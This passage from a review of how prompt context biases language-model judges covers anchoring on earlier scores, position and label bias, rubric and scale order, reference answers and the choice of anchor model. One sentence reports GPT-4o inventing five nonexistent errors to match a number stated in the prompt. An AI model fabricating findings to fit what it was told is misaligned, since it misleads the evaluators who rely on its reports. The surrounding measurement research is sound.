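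The new scores moved towards the old ones, as anchoring predicts. But all the old scores were below the pass mark, because Kapetanovic and colleagues were imitating a system in which accepted texts are not judged again. A judge that gives lower scores when told that a text has failed before would produce the same result. Showing the judge old scores above its usual score would separate the two explanations, since anchoring should then raise the new score.

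The full metadata prompt also introduced changes besides the old score. It generally lowered scores more than the sentence about a revision did, but the difference could come from the old score, the attempt number or the layout. Separating these effects would require a prompt with the same layout and an irrelevant number in place of the old score.

### Whether the value of the old score matters

People's judgements usually shift more when the anchor is further away. In Lockhead and King's equation for tones, for example, a judgement moves a fixed fraction of the distance towards the remembered value. If a judge did this with a text that it would otherwise give a 5, an old score of 1.0 would shift its score nearly four times as far as an old score of 3.9 would.

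Kapetanovic and colleagues tried old scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 with GPT-4.1, using a creative-writing answer that they picked because it showed a strong effect. The mean score was 5.00 without metadata, 4.80 with the sentence about a revision and 4.36 with the full metadata. The probability that the score began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to almost 100%. This probability was practically the same for all four old scores, so the presence of an old score seemed to matter much more than its value.

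The first digit's probability could miss a small effect of the old score's value, though. A mean of 4.36 implies that GPT-4.1 was giving decimal scores, and a change from 4.2 to 4.5 leaves the first digit at 4.

On a summarization answer, the value of the old score did matter. GPT-4.1's mean score fell from 4.25 to 3.82 with the full metadata, and the new score rose by 0.267 for each additional point in the old one. A judge that moved a fixed 26.7% of the way from 4.25 towards each of the four old scores would average 3.77, which is close to the observed 3.82.

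Tests on three Llama models do not settle the question. The smallest lowered its score by 0.12 whatever the old score was. The two larger ones hardly reacted to the metadata, so their results cannot show whether the old score's value mattered. GPT-4.1 resembled people on one text and perhaps not on the other. One possible reason is that the metadata in these tests always marked the text as failed, whether the old score was 1.0 or 3.9.

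In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (Yang, 2026), six models looked for language errors in 123 short passages. The prompt said that the text had "exactly" a certain number of errors, which was either two too high or two too low. The counts from four GPT and Claude models differed by 3.3 to 3.7 errors between the two prompts, or 82% to 94% of the four-error difference between the stated numbers. The counts from two Gemini models differed by only about 0.2. The stated number clearly affected the GPT and Claude models' counts, but these models may have been following an instruction. Stating the number of errors as a fact influences the answer more strongly than listing an old score among the metadata.

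### Wrong labels on compliance messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues also used 441 real messages from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier, based on Llama 3 8B, had labelled 219 of them correctly and 222 incorrectly.

GPT-4.1 first reviewed the 222 errors and corrected 21.6% of them without metadata, 23.0% when told that this was a revision, and 11.3% when given the full metadata, which included the classifier's wrong label. Mentioning the revision did not reduce corrections, so the drop must come from something else in the metadata, most plausibly the label.

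For the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers chose one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, a loss of 17 messages, while its agreement with the chosen wrong label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%, a gain of 16. Almost the whole net loss therefore went to the label in the prompt. If the metadata had only made GPT-4.1 less reliable, the lost answers would have been spread over both wrong labels, so the content of the earlier verdict mattered here. This is better evidence of assimilation than the lower scores are, because general harshness cannot explain it.

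### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two possible remedies on the compliance messages, making the judge reason through the criteria before answering and warning it that the metadata must not influence its judgement. The table shows the total number of correct answers for all 441 messages.

| Instruction | Correct without metadata | Correct with a wrong label in view | Loss |
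|---|---|---|---|
| None | 215 | 175 | 40 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 231 | 187 | 44 |
| Warning | 229 | 213 | 16 |

The warning prevented more than half of the loss. With the warning, accuracy on the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly was the same whether or not the wrong label was shown, although the confidence interval runs from a loss of 5.0 points to a gain of 4.6. Reasoning improved the totals slightly but did not reduce the effect of the label.

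The warning was less successful with numerical scores. On the summarization answer, the old scores lowered GPT-4.1's mean by 0.43 without either remedy, by 0.46 with the warning and by 0.63 with step-by-step reasoning. With the warning, GPT-4.1 still reacted to the presence of metadata, but the value of the old score no longer influenced it, and the slope fell from 0.267 to almost zero. Reasoning raised the slope to 0.506. It may have given GPT-4.1 more opportunities to use the old score in its argument, but the experiment did not examine this. All of these numerical results come from one judge and one text.

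Other experiments on reasoning used estimation questions instead of grading. Huang and colleagues asked 11 models 100 questions, such as how many fjords Norway has. Before each question, they either asked whether the answer was higher or lower than an anchor or mentioned an unrelated number. They counted a question as anchored if the effect was statistically significant and exceeded a minimum size. The share of anchored questions ranged from 22% to 61% across models. The two reasoning models had the lowest shares, 22% and 25%, but GPT-4o's was only slightly higher at 27%, and these models differ in many ways besides reasoning.

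They also tried remedies on two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A prompt to think carefully slightly increased the share of anchored questions in both. Asking the model to set its own standard for rethinking the question before answering cut the share from 35% to 25% for Llama but left it at about 40% for Qwen. More reasoning did not reduce anchoring in *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) either. Asking models to restate the anchor before answering modestly reduced the effect on all five questions, but the reduction was not statistically significant, and the effect increased in one model.

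An evaluator who adds a warning therefore has to test it on the particular judge and task. If the judge does not need the earlier score, removing it from the prompt has no drawback and prevents any effect of its mere presence.

### Where anchoring arises inside models

Causal tracing can help locate where in a model an anchor affects the answer. The researcher runs the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, then repeats the corrupted run, restoring the internal values for one token at one layer from the normal run. If this brings back much of the original answer, those values probably helped to produce it.

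Huang and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B on ten questions that had already shown anchoring. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered mainly in the first half of the model's 32 layers. They call the effect shallow because it seems to arise early in processing.

This does not hold for every model family. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, gave four models 100 multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options. A sentence before each question described a slot machine that had stopped on a low or a high number. In the control version, a string of Xs of the same length replaced the number. The experiment with old scores lacked this kind of control. In all four models, high numbers raised the average answer and low numbers lowered it relative to the control, so the number itself caused a shift in both directions.

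The connections that carried the effect were concentrated in earlier layers in the two Llama models and in middle to late layers in the two Qwen models. Within each model, low and high anchors acted mostly through the same connections. About two-thirds of the most important 5% were shared, and the connections identified with low anchors accounted for the effect of high anchors almost as well. If earlier scores work the same way, a high score should raise a judge's score through mostly the same connections through which a low score reduces it. However, neither study traced the effect of a score in a grading prompt.

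Susceptibility to anchoring also varies with the task. Earlier scores hardly changed the grades Llama 3.1 8B gave, but its anchoring index was 0.39 on the questions that began with a comparison.

### When an earlier score is useful information

Moving towards an earlier number is not always a mistake. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), anchors had no effect on gpt-oss-120B's median answer to general-knowledge questions. For questions about invented quantities, the index was between 0.90 and 1.01, so the model more or less repeated the anchor. The anchor was the only information it had about those quantities, so using it may have been reasonable.

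The source of the number should therefore matter. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave six models factual questions with an anchor that came either from an unrelated random-number generator or from a supposedly reliable source. On average, random numbers had little effect on two recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, while the answers of the much smaller Qwen3 8B followed them almost completely, with an index of 0.95. GPT-6.1 Sol already knew many of the answers, whereas a judge grading a new text has no known answer to recall.

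The judges that saw random old scores had no such label. Given what they were shown, a low score for an earlier attempt was weak evidence that the new version was also poor, so some shift towards that score could be justified. The shift was still an error in the experiment because the scores were unrelated to the texts.

The compliance experiment likewise measured only the harm from wrong labels. The old classifier's real labels were correct for about half of the messages, as were GPT-4.1's answers without metadata. They would have misled GPT-4.1 on some messages and might have helped it on others, so the loss of 40 correct answers does not estimate their net effect.

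In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, Preiss and Yang (2026) had models review 98 research papers on a scale from 1 to 4, with or without the rounded average score from human experts in the prompt. Including the expert score raised the share of papers on which the model matched the experts by 6 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt. The models did not simply copy the score they were shown. When Preiss and Yang supplied each of the four possible scores in turn, the final score matched the supplied one 32% of the time, compared with 25% for a model that ignored it. The correlation between the supplied and final scores was 0.32.

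The gain in accuracy is partly circular, because the supplied score was also the correct answer. The written reviews improved less clearly. When a model had scored a paper too high and the expert score brought it down, its review still covered only about a quarter of the weaknesses the experts had raised. Yang found a similar gap with error counts. In a follow-up on 83 passages, stating the true number of errors raised a measure of agreement on the count by 0.22 on average, but raised a measure of the corrections by only 0.04. GPT-4o invented five errors in one passage to match a number that was too high.

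An earlier score is most useful when the goal is the best single estimate and the score comes from a reliable grader who judged the same version of the text. If the goal is an independent second opinion, even an accurate score should be left out of the prompt. Suppose the first score is 2 and a second judge would give a 4 in a fresh context. If the second judge sees the 2 and moves a quarter of the way towards it, it gives 3.5. The average of the two scores is then 2.75 instead of 3, which gives the first score an effective weight of 62.5% instead of 50%. The two judges also seem to agree more closely than they do. An evaluator can avoid both problems by collecting the second score in a fresh context and then combining the two, with more weight on the more reliable one.

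## Experiments that change the order of answers, criteria or scale points

Rearranging the material in a prompt can also change a judge's verdict. A shift caused by presentation alone is always an error, because the order of two answers or the direction of a scale gives no information about the text, whereas an earlier score might.

### Which answer comes first

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found strong position bias in all the language-model judges they tested, most of which favoured the first answer. Order affects people too. Lockhead and King's listeners often heard a difference between two identical tones played one after the other.

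An evaluator can measure position bias by showing each pair of answers in both orders. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) had judges compare answers on a scale from +2 (the first is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Swapping the answers reverses the sign of a preference for an answer but not of a preference for a position. If a judge gives +2 when answer A is first and 0 when answer B is first, half the difference (1) is its preference for A, and half the sum (1) is its preference for the first position. Two of the three judges slightly favoured the second position, but their verdicts depended mostly on quality. The third favoured the first position, and its verdicts depended more on position than on quality.

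Recent language-model judges differ widely in position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges pairs of chatbot answers from the benchmark MT-Bench in both orders. Without position bias, the first answer should win half the time. The deviation from one half was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, but 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Norman and colleagues conclude that frontier and reasoning models are less biased, but GPT-5.4 deviated by 8.3 points and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini by 1.3. The two most biased judges also gave almost the same verdicts when they repeated the test, so repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal the bias.

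These figures measure only the net preference, so a judge that wrongly favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in equally many others would have a deviation of zero. Counting the pairs whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped avoids this problem. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), verdicts were inconsistent on 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 44% for Qwen 3 4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

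Position bias also depends on the material being judged. GPT-4o-mini had a net deviation of only 4.7 points on MT-Bench, but in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) it chose the same position in both orders for 78.7% of pairs in one set of long texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 deviated by 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used news summaries from the SummEval collection, it chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first only once.

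### The quality gap and what swapping repairs

Order matters most when two answers are about equally good. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, cite work by Shi and colleagues in which the quality gap between the answers had a significant effect on position bias, while the difference in length did not. A statistical model that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose in *OSCAR* helps explain why. Leaving out its terms for length and model family, it is:

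log-odds of choosing the first answer = sensitivity × quality gap + position effect

Suppose the position effect adds 1 to an answer's log-odds of winning when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second. If two answers are equally good, each wins 73% of the time when it comes first and 27% when it comes second, a difference of 46 points. If one answer's quality advantage adds 3 to its log-odds, it wins 98% of the time when it comes first and 88% when it comes second, a difference of only 10 points, although the position effect is the same. *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, compared two agents with a large gap in quality, Claude Opus and a version of Claude Haiku weakened by turning off its reasoning. The same agent stayed ahead on all five measures after their order was swapped.

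Averaging the verdicts from both orders removes the preference for a position, so two equally good answers each win half the time. But it also makes the judge look less sensitive to quality than it is. Suppose a judge chooses the first of two equally good answers 90% of the time. Then suppose one answer is made slightly better, so that an unbiased judge with the same sensitivity would choose it 62% of the time. The biased judge chooses it 94% of the time when it comes first and 15% when it comes second, an average of 55%.

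Liu and colleagues show that when two answers are nearly equal in quality, a judge's apparent sensitivity is its true sensitivity multiplied by 1 − D², where D is the probability that the judge chooses the first of two equal answers minus the probability that it chooses the second. In the example, D is 0.8, so the multiplier is 0.36. The better answer still wins more often on average, but the evaluator needs almost three times as many comparisons to detect a small difference. An evaluator who drops judges with low apparent sensitivity may discard this one by mistake.

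Liu and colleagues tested the formula on 15 real judges, and the loss of sensitivity was close to the prediction. For Llama 4 Scout, averaging over both orders left only 54% of the sensitivity that they estimated with a separate position term. Adding this term also changed the top-ranked model on MT-Bench from Claude v1 to GPT-4, which human voters also ranked first. But one judge chose the first answer in more than 99% of swapped comparisons, and its estimated sensitivity was zero even with the position term.

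In most prompts, the first answer also carries the label A, so a preference for the first position looks the same as a preference for the letter. Padolsey reports in *LLM Judges Are Unreliable* that eight models chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Neutral labels reduced the preference by 4 to 7 points. With one style of label, telling the models to avoid position bias increased their preference for the second answer by more than 5 points.

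Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, varied each answer's letter label and position separately. They tested three typed decision models, which return a choice or a score with probabilities instead of writing an answer. With summaries, coming second raised an answer's probability of winning by 6.1 points in one model, Jev, while the letter hardly mattered. In another, Clef Flash, position had no effect, but the letter B raised the probability by 8.2 points for summaries and lowered it by 8.6 for jokes. Swapping the texts while keeping the letters in place cancels both preferences on average.

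### The order of rubric levels and criteria

A judge that scores one answer at a time still chooses from a list if the rubric describes each score. Xu and colleagues tested whether the order of this list matters. They gave six judges a five-point rubric in ten orders, in which each score and its description appeared twice in every position. A judge that ignored the order would choose each position 20% of the time. The table shows how often the judges chose the first and last positions when scoring summaries from SummEval.

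| Judge | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The direction of the bias depends on the judge, so no single order suits all judges. The larger GPT-OSS model was less biased than the smaller one, but the larger Gemma model was more biased.

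Averaging over the ten balanced orders gives every score the same chance to benefit from its position. Xu and colleagues compared these ten judgements with ten in the usual order and ten in random orders. The balanced orders agreed better with human ratings than the usual order did in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mainly for the most biased judges. They were hardly better than random orders. Three balanced orders achieved 70% of the improvement and five achieved 87%, while repeating the usual order ten times achieved only 8%. An instruction to ignore the order left the bias almost unchanged, but adding two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced it by about a third.

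Replacing scores from the usual order with averages over balanced orders changed the top-ranked answer for 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias may not explain all of these changes, because averaging can also separate answers that tie on whole-number scores. GPT-OSS 120B had almost no position bias, but its top-ranked answer changed for 21% to 38% of prompts.

Many prompts ask a judge to score several criteria at once, such as coherence, relevance and fluency. When Xu and colleagues changed the order of the criteria, the scores changed significantly in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's mean scores in its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and reached 0.80 in one case. Some gap would appear by chance even if order had no effect, because the calculation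 always subtracts the lowest mean from the highest. Padolsey found that clarity scores were about 3.5% lower when judges scored clarity last.

Earlier scores in the same answer may explain part of this effect. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score four qualities of a summary in one answer. Summaries that scored high for coherence also tended to score high for consistency, which is assimilation to the earlier score. Some correlation is legitimate, because good summaries are often good in both respects, but Stureborg and colleagues considered this one too strong. They then moved coherence to different places in the list and concluded that the scores before it influenced its score. This resembles the way people's errors carry over from one tone to the next. Scoring each criterion in a fresh context would remove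 the earlier scores but require one call per criterion.

### Reversing the numbers

Swapping the meanings of 1 and 5 should not change a judge's assessment of a text. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* with seven judges on five benchmarks. In the reversed version of a five-point scale, 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. They subtracted each reversed score from 6, so a 2 became a 4, and compared the result with the ordinary score. They also repeated the ordinary test to see how often scores changed without the reversal.

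The repetition was essential for separating the effect of reversal from the judges' ordinary inconsistency. On SummEval, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 gave matching scores in the two directions about equally often (80.8% and 81.9%). But Gemma repeated its own ordinary scores 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%, so reversal lowered agreement by 17 percentage points for Gemma and by 4 for GPT-5.4. Reversal lowered agreement in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and by more than 2 percentage points in 30 of them. The largest drop was 33 percentage points, for Gemma on MT-Bench, although that test used a ten-point scale, on which exact matches are harder.

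Criteria that a judge can check against a source seem more stable. For six of the seven judges, reversal had the least effect on consistency (whether a summary agrees with the article) and the most on coherence or relevance. The seventh, GPT-5.4, had its largest loss on consistency.

Kim and colleagues suggest averaging a score from the ordinary scale with one from the reversed scale. This mixed average usually agreed better with human ratings or correct answers than a single score did, but it used two judgements instead of one. When they compared it with averages of two ordinary scores and of two reversed scores, it did not clearly beat both in any of 20 tests. On one benchmark, Gemma's mixed average was 2.8 points more accurate than the average of two ordinary scores but only 0.2 points more accurate than that of two reversed ones, so most of the gain seems to come from the reversed scale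 itself.

Mertens and colleagues reversed the numbers for people in their first brightness experiment, so that higher numbers meant darker rectangles. Each participant rated eight rectangles five times on both the ordinary and the reversed scale, while a reference rectangle with the value 10 stayed on the screen. On the reversed scale, a rectangle that looked twice as dark as the reference should get 20. The researchers divided 100 by each reversed rating, which converts this 20 to 5, the correct rating on the ordinary scale.

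Someone who judges by differences rather than ratios will give inconsistent answers when the scale is reversed. Suppose they rate a bright rectangle 18 and a dark one 2, each 8 away from the standard of 10. On the reversed scale they give 2 and 18, which convert to 50 and 5.6 on the original scale, so both rectangles seem brighter than before. The participants' ratings shifted in the same way, even with the standard in view.

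The same explanation does not work for the language models, because a scale from 1 to 5, unlike magnitude estimation, has equal room on both sides of the middle. Padolsey suggests that models learn from material such as star ratings that higher numbers are better. A judge that has learned this might sometimes give an excellent text a 5 on the reversed scale, which converts to a 1 on the original scale. Kim and colleagues report how often scores disagreed but not whether they rose or fell, so their results can't test this idea.

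Agrawal and Mamidi report that reversing the scale raised the mean converted score in five of nine combinations of model and task and lowered it in four, with changes from −3.9% to +2.5% of the scale's length. The models' scores therefore did not shift in a common direction, unlike those of the people who rated brightness. Reversing the scale also changed the order in which the models read the score descriptions, so a preference for a position in the list may have contributed to the shifts.

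Experimenters can also reverse a pairwise comparison by asking which answer is worse instead of which is better. Clef Flash chose the same response as both more helpful and less helpful in 67.7% of pairs, while the other two models did so in 9% to 14%. Clef Flash's agreement with human preferences fell from 61.9% to 46.1% when the question asked for the less helpful response.

### How much presentation matters overall

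Agrawal and Mamidi compared the effects of presentation changes and other influences on scores for the same texts. The table shows the largest change in the mean score, in either direction, across three models and three tasks. The last column gives this change in points on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Change in the prompt | Largest shift, % of scale length | Points on a 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Text labelled 2 instead of 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 |
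| Text labelled B instead of A | 1.35 | 0.05 |
| "Human-written" instead of "AI-written" | 1.57 | 0.06 |
| Reversed scale | 3.86 | 0.15 |
| Seven-level rubric | 7.63 | 0.31 |
| Three-level rubric | 7.94 | 0.32 |
| High instead of low rating from an earlier automated judge | 19.12 | 0.76 |
| Praise instead of criticism from earlier readers | 21.17 | 0.85 |

The opinions of other people or judges moved the scores most, while labels and claims about authorship hardly moved them. Labels mattered more in pairwise choices, where a small preference can decide between two close answers. The rubrics with three and seven levels also used different descriptions, so their effects cannot be attributed to the number of levels alone.

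Scores can change while ranks stay nearly the same. The three-level rubric raised Jev's relevance scores for summaries by 5.9% of the scale, or 0.23 points on a scale from 1 to 5, but the new scores had a rank correlation of 0.98 with its ordinary scores. The change would hardly affect a ranking, but more summaries would reach a fixed pass mark. Clef Flash's ranking of the same summaries was less stable, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.94 for the three altered scales.

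Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, compared 120 designs, one for each combination of ten models, three prompt lengths and four scales. Each design rated the sentiment and toxicity of more than 500 sentences, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 1 to 7. On average, a design's mean score differed from the human mean by 0.11 points. Errors on individual sentences were larger, averaging 0.37 points for sentiment.

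Changing only the scale shifted the mean by 0.13 points on average, compared with 0.11 for changing the model and 0.10 for changing the length of the prompt. But one change of scale moved a toxicity judge's mean by 0.93 points. A scale from −3 to +3 was the main cause. Judges using it rated sentences as too toxic, probably because they treated 0 as "neutral" instead of moderately toxic. Without that scale, the average effect of scale on toxicity ratings fell from 0.19 to 0.07 points. Longer prompts that explained the scores also reduced the problem.

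In a separate test, judges compared answers to difficult questions with the correct answers and marked them right or wrong. Their average accuracy was 96.5% and hardly changed with the length of the prompt. But wrong answers marked right made up 81% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. Vaugrante and Hagendorff therefore recommend checking the direction of a judge's errors as well as its accuracy.

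## Tests of giving the judge a fixed standard

A standard, unlike a rubric, is an item that already has a place on the scale. Giving the judge one might stop its scores from shifting with whatever else is in the prompt. Psychologists never agreed on whether standards do this for people. Researchers who work with language models have put scored examples in the judge's prompt, compared every system with the same opponent, and had judges regrade the same items at intervals to check whether the judge had changed.

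### A scored example in the prompt

Ryan Lail and Luke Markham of the evaluation company Composo AI tested scored examples in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. They used 1,753 items from RewardBench 2, a benchmark where each item has a request, one correct answer and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 scored each answer from 1 to 10 in a separate call. It got an item right only if the correct answer scored higher than all the others, so a tie for first place counted as a mistake.

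For each item, Lail and Markham picked another item at random, had GPT-5.4 score an answer to it, and put that request, answer and score into the prompt. The table shows how often the judge then picked the correct answer.

| Example in the prompt | One call per answer | Average of eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
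| Answer from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one call, every kind of example helped slightly. The bad answer helped most, perhaps because it is easier to see that an answer beats a bad one than that it matches a good one. An example from another category, such as a maths answer in a prompt about safety, did as well as a good answer from the same category. This suggests the examples helped by showing the judge how to use the scale rather than by teaching it about the subject. But the 95% interval for the judge without an example extends about 2 points either way, so the order of the four examples could easily be due to chance.

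The gain from the example disappeared when Lail and Markham averaged eight calls. They think averaging had already removed most of the random variation that the example would have reduced. Adding one sentence about what matters most in the category raised accuracy by 3.0 points with one call and still raised it by 2.1 points with eight.

These percentages measure how well the judge picks the best of four answers. They do not measure whether its scores are stable, since lowering all four scores by 2 points would not change the winner. The example also changed with each item, and the same judge had scored it in a single call, so it could not correct a judge that was generally too harsh. Each answer had its own prompt, so there were no neighbouring answers whose influence the example could have reduced.

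### Reference answers with scores attached

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured changes in the scores themselves. While evaluating a financial-advice assistant, they had noticed that adding one example of a 4-point answer to the judge's prompt shifted the scores of unrelated answers. To study this problem, they had five judges score answers from 1 to 5, first with an ordinary rubric and no reference answer, then with one part of the prompt changed at a time. They listed the rubric's levels from 5 down to 1 or in random order, replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals, or added a 5-point reference answer to the same question.

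The table shows the percentage of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers.

| Judge | Levels from 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference scored 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6 | 22.6 | 18.2 | 16.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2 | 30.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 28.6 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 28.9 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.2 | 34.9 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 36.5 |
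| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0 | 28.0 | 25.4 | 21.8 | 35.4 |

The reference answer had the largest effect on four of the five judges on BiGGen Bench. With FLASK, a second set of 2,001 answers, it had the largest effect on all five and changed 41% to 49% of scores. Across both sets, it moved scores by an average of 0.41 to 0.77 points, compared with 0.19 to 0.53 for the other changes. On BiGGen Bench, GPT-4o was the most stable judge when the order or labels changed but the least stable when it received a reference answer. The percentages include any changes that would have occurred if the judges had scored the same answers again with the same prompt.

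A reference answer that changes a judge's scores can also bring them closer to human ratings. Of the reference answers that Li and colleagues tried, those scored 5 were consistently among the best for agreement with people. Without a reference answer, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.567 on BiGGen Bench and 0.553 on FLASK. With a reference answer and a majority vote over three calls, it rose to 0.605 and 0.634, though the vote may account for part of the rise.

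Reference answers with lower scores could bias the judge. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to produce answers that deserved each score from 1 to 4, with one model writing and the other checking. Given one of these as a reference, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give other answers a similar score, which is assimilation to the standard. A judge that used a 2-point answer properly would give a 2 to answers of about the same quality and higher scores to better ones.

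It is unclear whether the reference answer's text or its score drew the judge's scores towards the reference score. Kapetanovic and colleagues showed judges an old score with no separate item to compare, whereas here the reference answers with higher scores were also better. Attaching different scores to the same reference answer would separate the two effects. A full-mark answer also shows the judge what a correct response contains, so it may improve agreement with people without making the judge use the scale more consistently.

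Judges rely heavily on the content of a reference. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five models marked answers to 1,151 physics questions from schools and textbooks, and their marks were averaged and compared with human marks. The average error was 12.7% of the available marks without a solution in the prompt, 8.3% with the correct solution, and 31.6% with a deliberately wrong one. The wrong solution had less effect on the ranking of the answers, lowering the rank correlation with human marks from 0.85 without a solution to 0.77.

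### Several standards with human marks

Yeadon and colleagues also tested a set of standards that covered the range of human marks. The same five models gave a mark out of 100 to each of 55 scripts, and each script contained five short physics essays. One version of the prompt included five other scripts with their human marks, chosen from near the bottom, the middle and near the top of the class.

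| Markers | Mean mark | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 66.3 | 6.1 |
| Models, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 |
| Models, marking guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 |
| Models, guidance and five marked scripts | 64.0 | 4.3 |

The marked scripts raised the models' average mark almost to the human average, which the written guidance had not done. Every model's marks also came closer to the human marks. Gemini 3 Pro's average error fell from 25.1 to 3.4 marks.

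However, the models were no better at telling which scripts were good. Their rank correlation with the human marks stayed near zero. The human markers hardly agreed with each other either (an average rank correlation of 0.05), so there was almost no reliable order for the models to match.

The low agreement between people also makes the small errors less impressive. Yeadon and colleagues compared the models with the average of five human markers, and when markers disagree this much, their averages vary little from script to script. Given the reported spread and agreement, the averages should have a standard deviation of about 3 marks, so the marks on the five example scripts probably covered only about 10 points. By the same estimate, a judge that gave every script 66 would be wrong by about 2.3 marks on average, compared with 3.0 for the best of the five models.

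The models therefore learned from the standards what marks people usually give. This is useful if the marks must match the scale of earlier human marks, but it can be mistaken for better judgement.

### One opponent for every comparison

In a pairwise benchmark, the anchor model is the standard. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of anchor model matters. They had five judges compare every pair of 22 systems on all 750 prompts of the benchmark Arena-Hard v2.0, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. This let them compare, for each judge, the ranking based on all pairs with the ranking that each anchor model would have produced alone.

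With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's tau between the two rankings ranged from 0.818 with OpenAI's o3 as the anchor model to 0.957 with Gemma 3 27B. Of the 231 pairs that the 22 systems make, 21 were reversed relative to the full ranking when o3 was the anchor, and 5 when Gemma was. The best anchor models were in the middle of the ranking, and the strongest and weakest did badly. o3, which DeepSeek-V3 ranked as the strongest system, was the worst anchor model with all five judges. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found the same pattern with 11 older systems on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, where tau fell as low as 0.600. They also found that the choice of anchor model affected agreement with human rankings about as much as the choice of judge did.

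An extreme opponent gives little information because it beats almost everyone or loses to almost everyone. If o3's answer is better than both A's and B's, two losses reveal nothing about whether A is better than B. Suppose the judge can only declare a win or a loss, and a share p of the systems beat the anchor model on a given prompt. A pair of systems gets different verdicts only if one of them beats the anchor model and the other doesn't, so the share of pairs that the prompt separates is roughly:

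2p(1 − p)

This is 50% when half the systems win, 18% when a tenth of them win, and 0% when none do. o3 beat every other system on about 500 of the 750 prompts.

The judges in the experiment could also call a win slight or clear, which separates some pairs of systems even when both lose to the anchor model. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, an average of 45.5% of pairs got different verdicts on a prompt when the anchor was o3, and 61.1% when it was o3 Mini. Prompts on which both systems get the same verdict don't help rank them, which matters when the systems are close. A one-sided test with 80% power needs 617 prompts that separate two systems to detect that one wins 55% of them. Getting that many would take about 1,000 prompts in total with o3 Mini as the anchor and nearly 1,400 with o3, both more than the benchmark contains.

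This partly resembles Engen and Levy's result that people's numbers were most spread out when the standard came from the middle of the range. In both cases, an extreme standard makes it harder to tell the other items apart.

The causes differ, though. A listener who hears a very loud standard can still give 2 to one soft tone and 1 to another, and it is unclear why the ratio between the numbers changes. A judge that compares two weak answers with a very strong one may have no verdict left except "clearly worse" for both. Even a judge whose assessment of an answer never depended on the opponent would lose information this way. The results for anchor models therefore mostly reflect a short response scale and are weak evidence of a context effect.

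The opponent may also change the criteria a judge applies, which would be a real context effect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges' preferences were not transitive: a judge could prefer A to the anchor model and the anchor model to B, but B to A. More prompts would make up for uninformative comparisons, but would not correct a judge that applies different criteria to different opponents.

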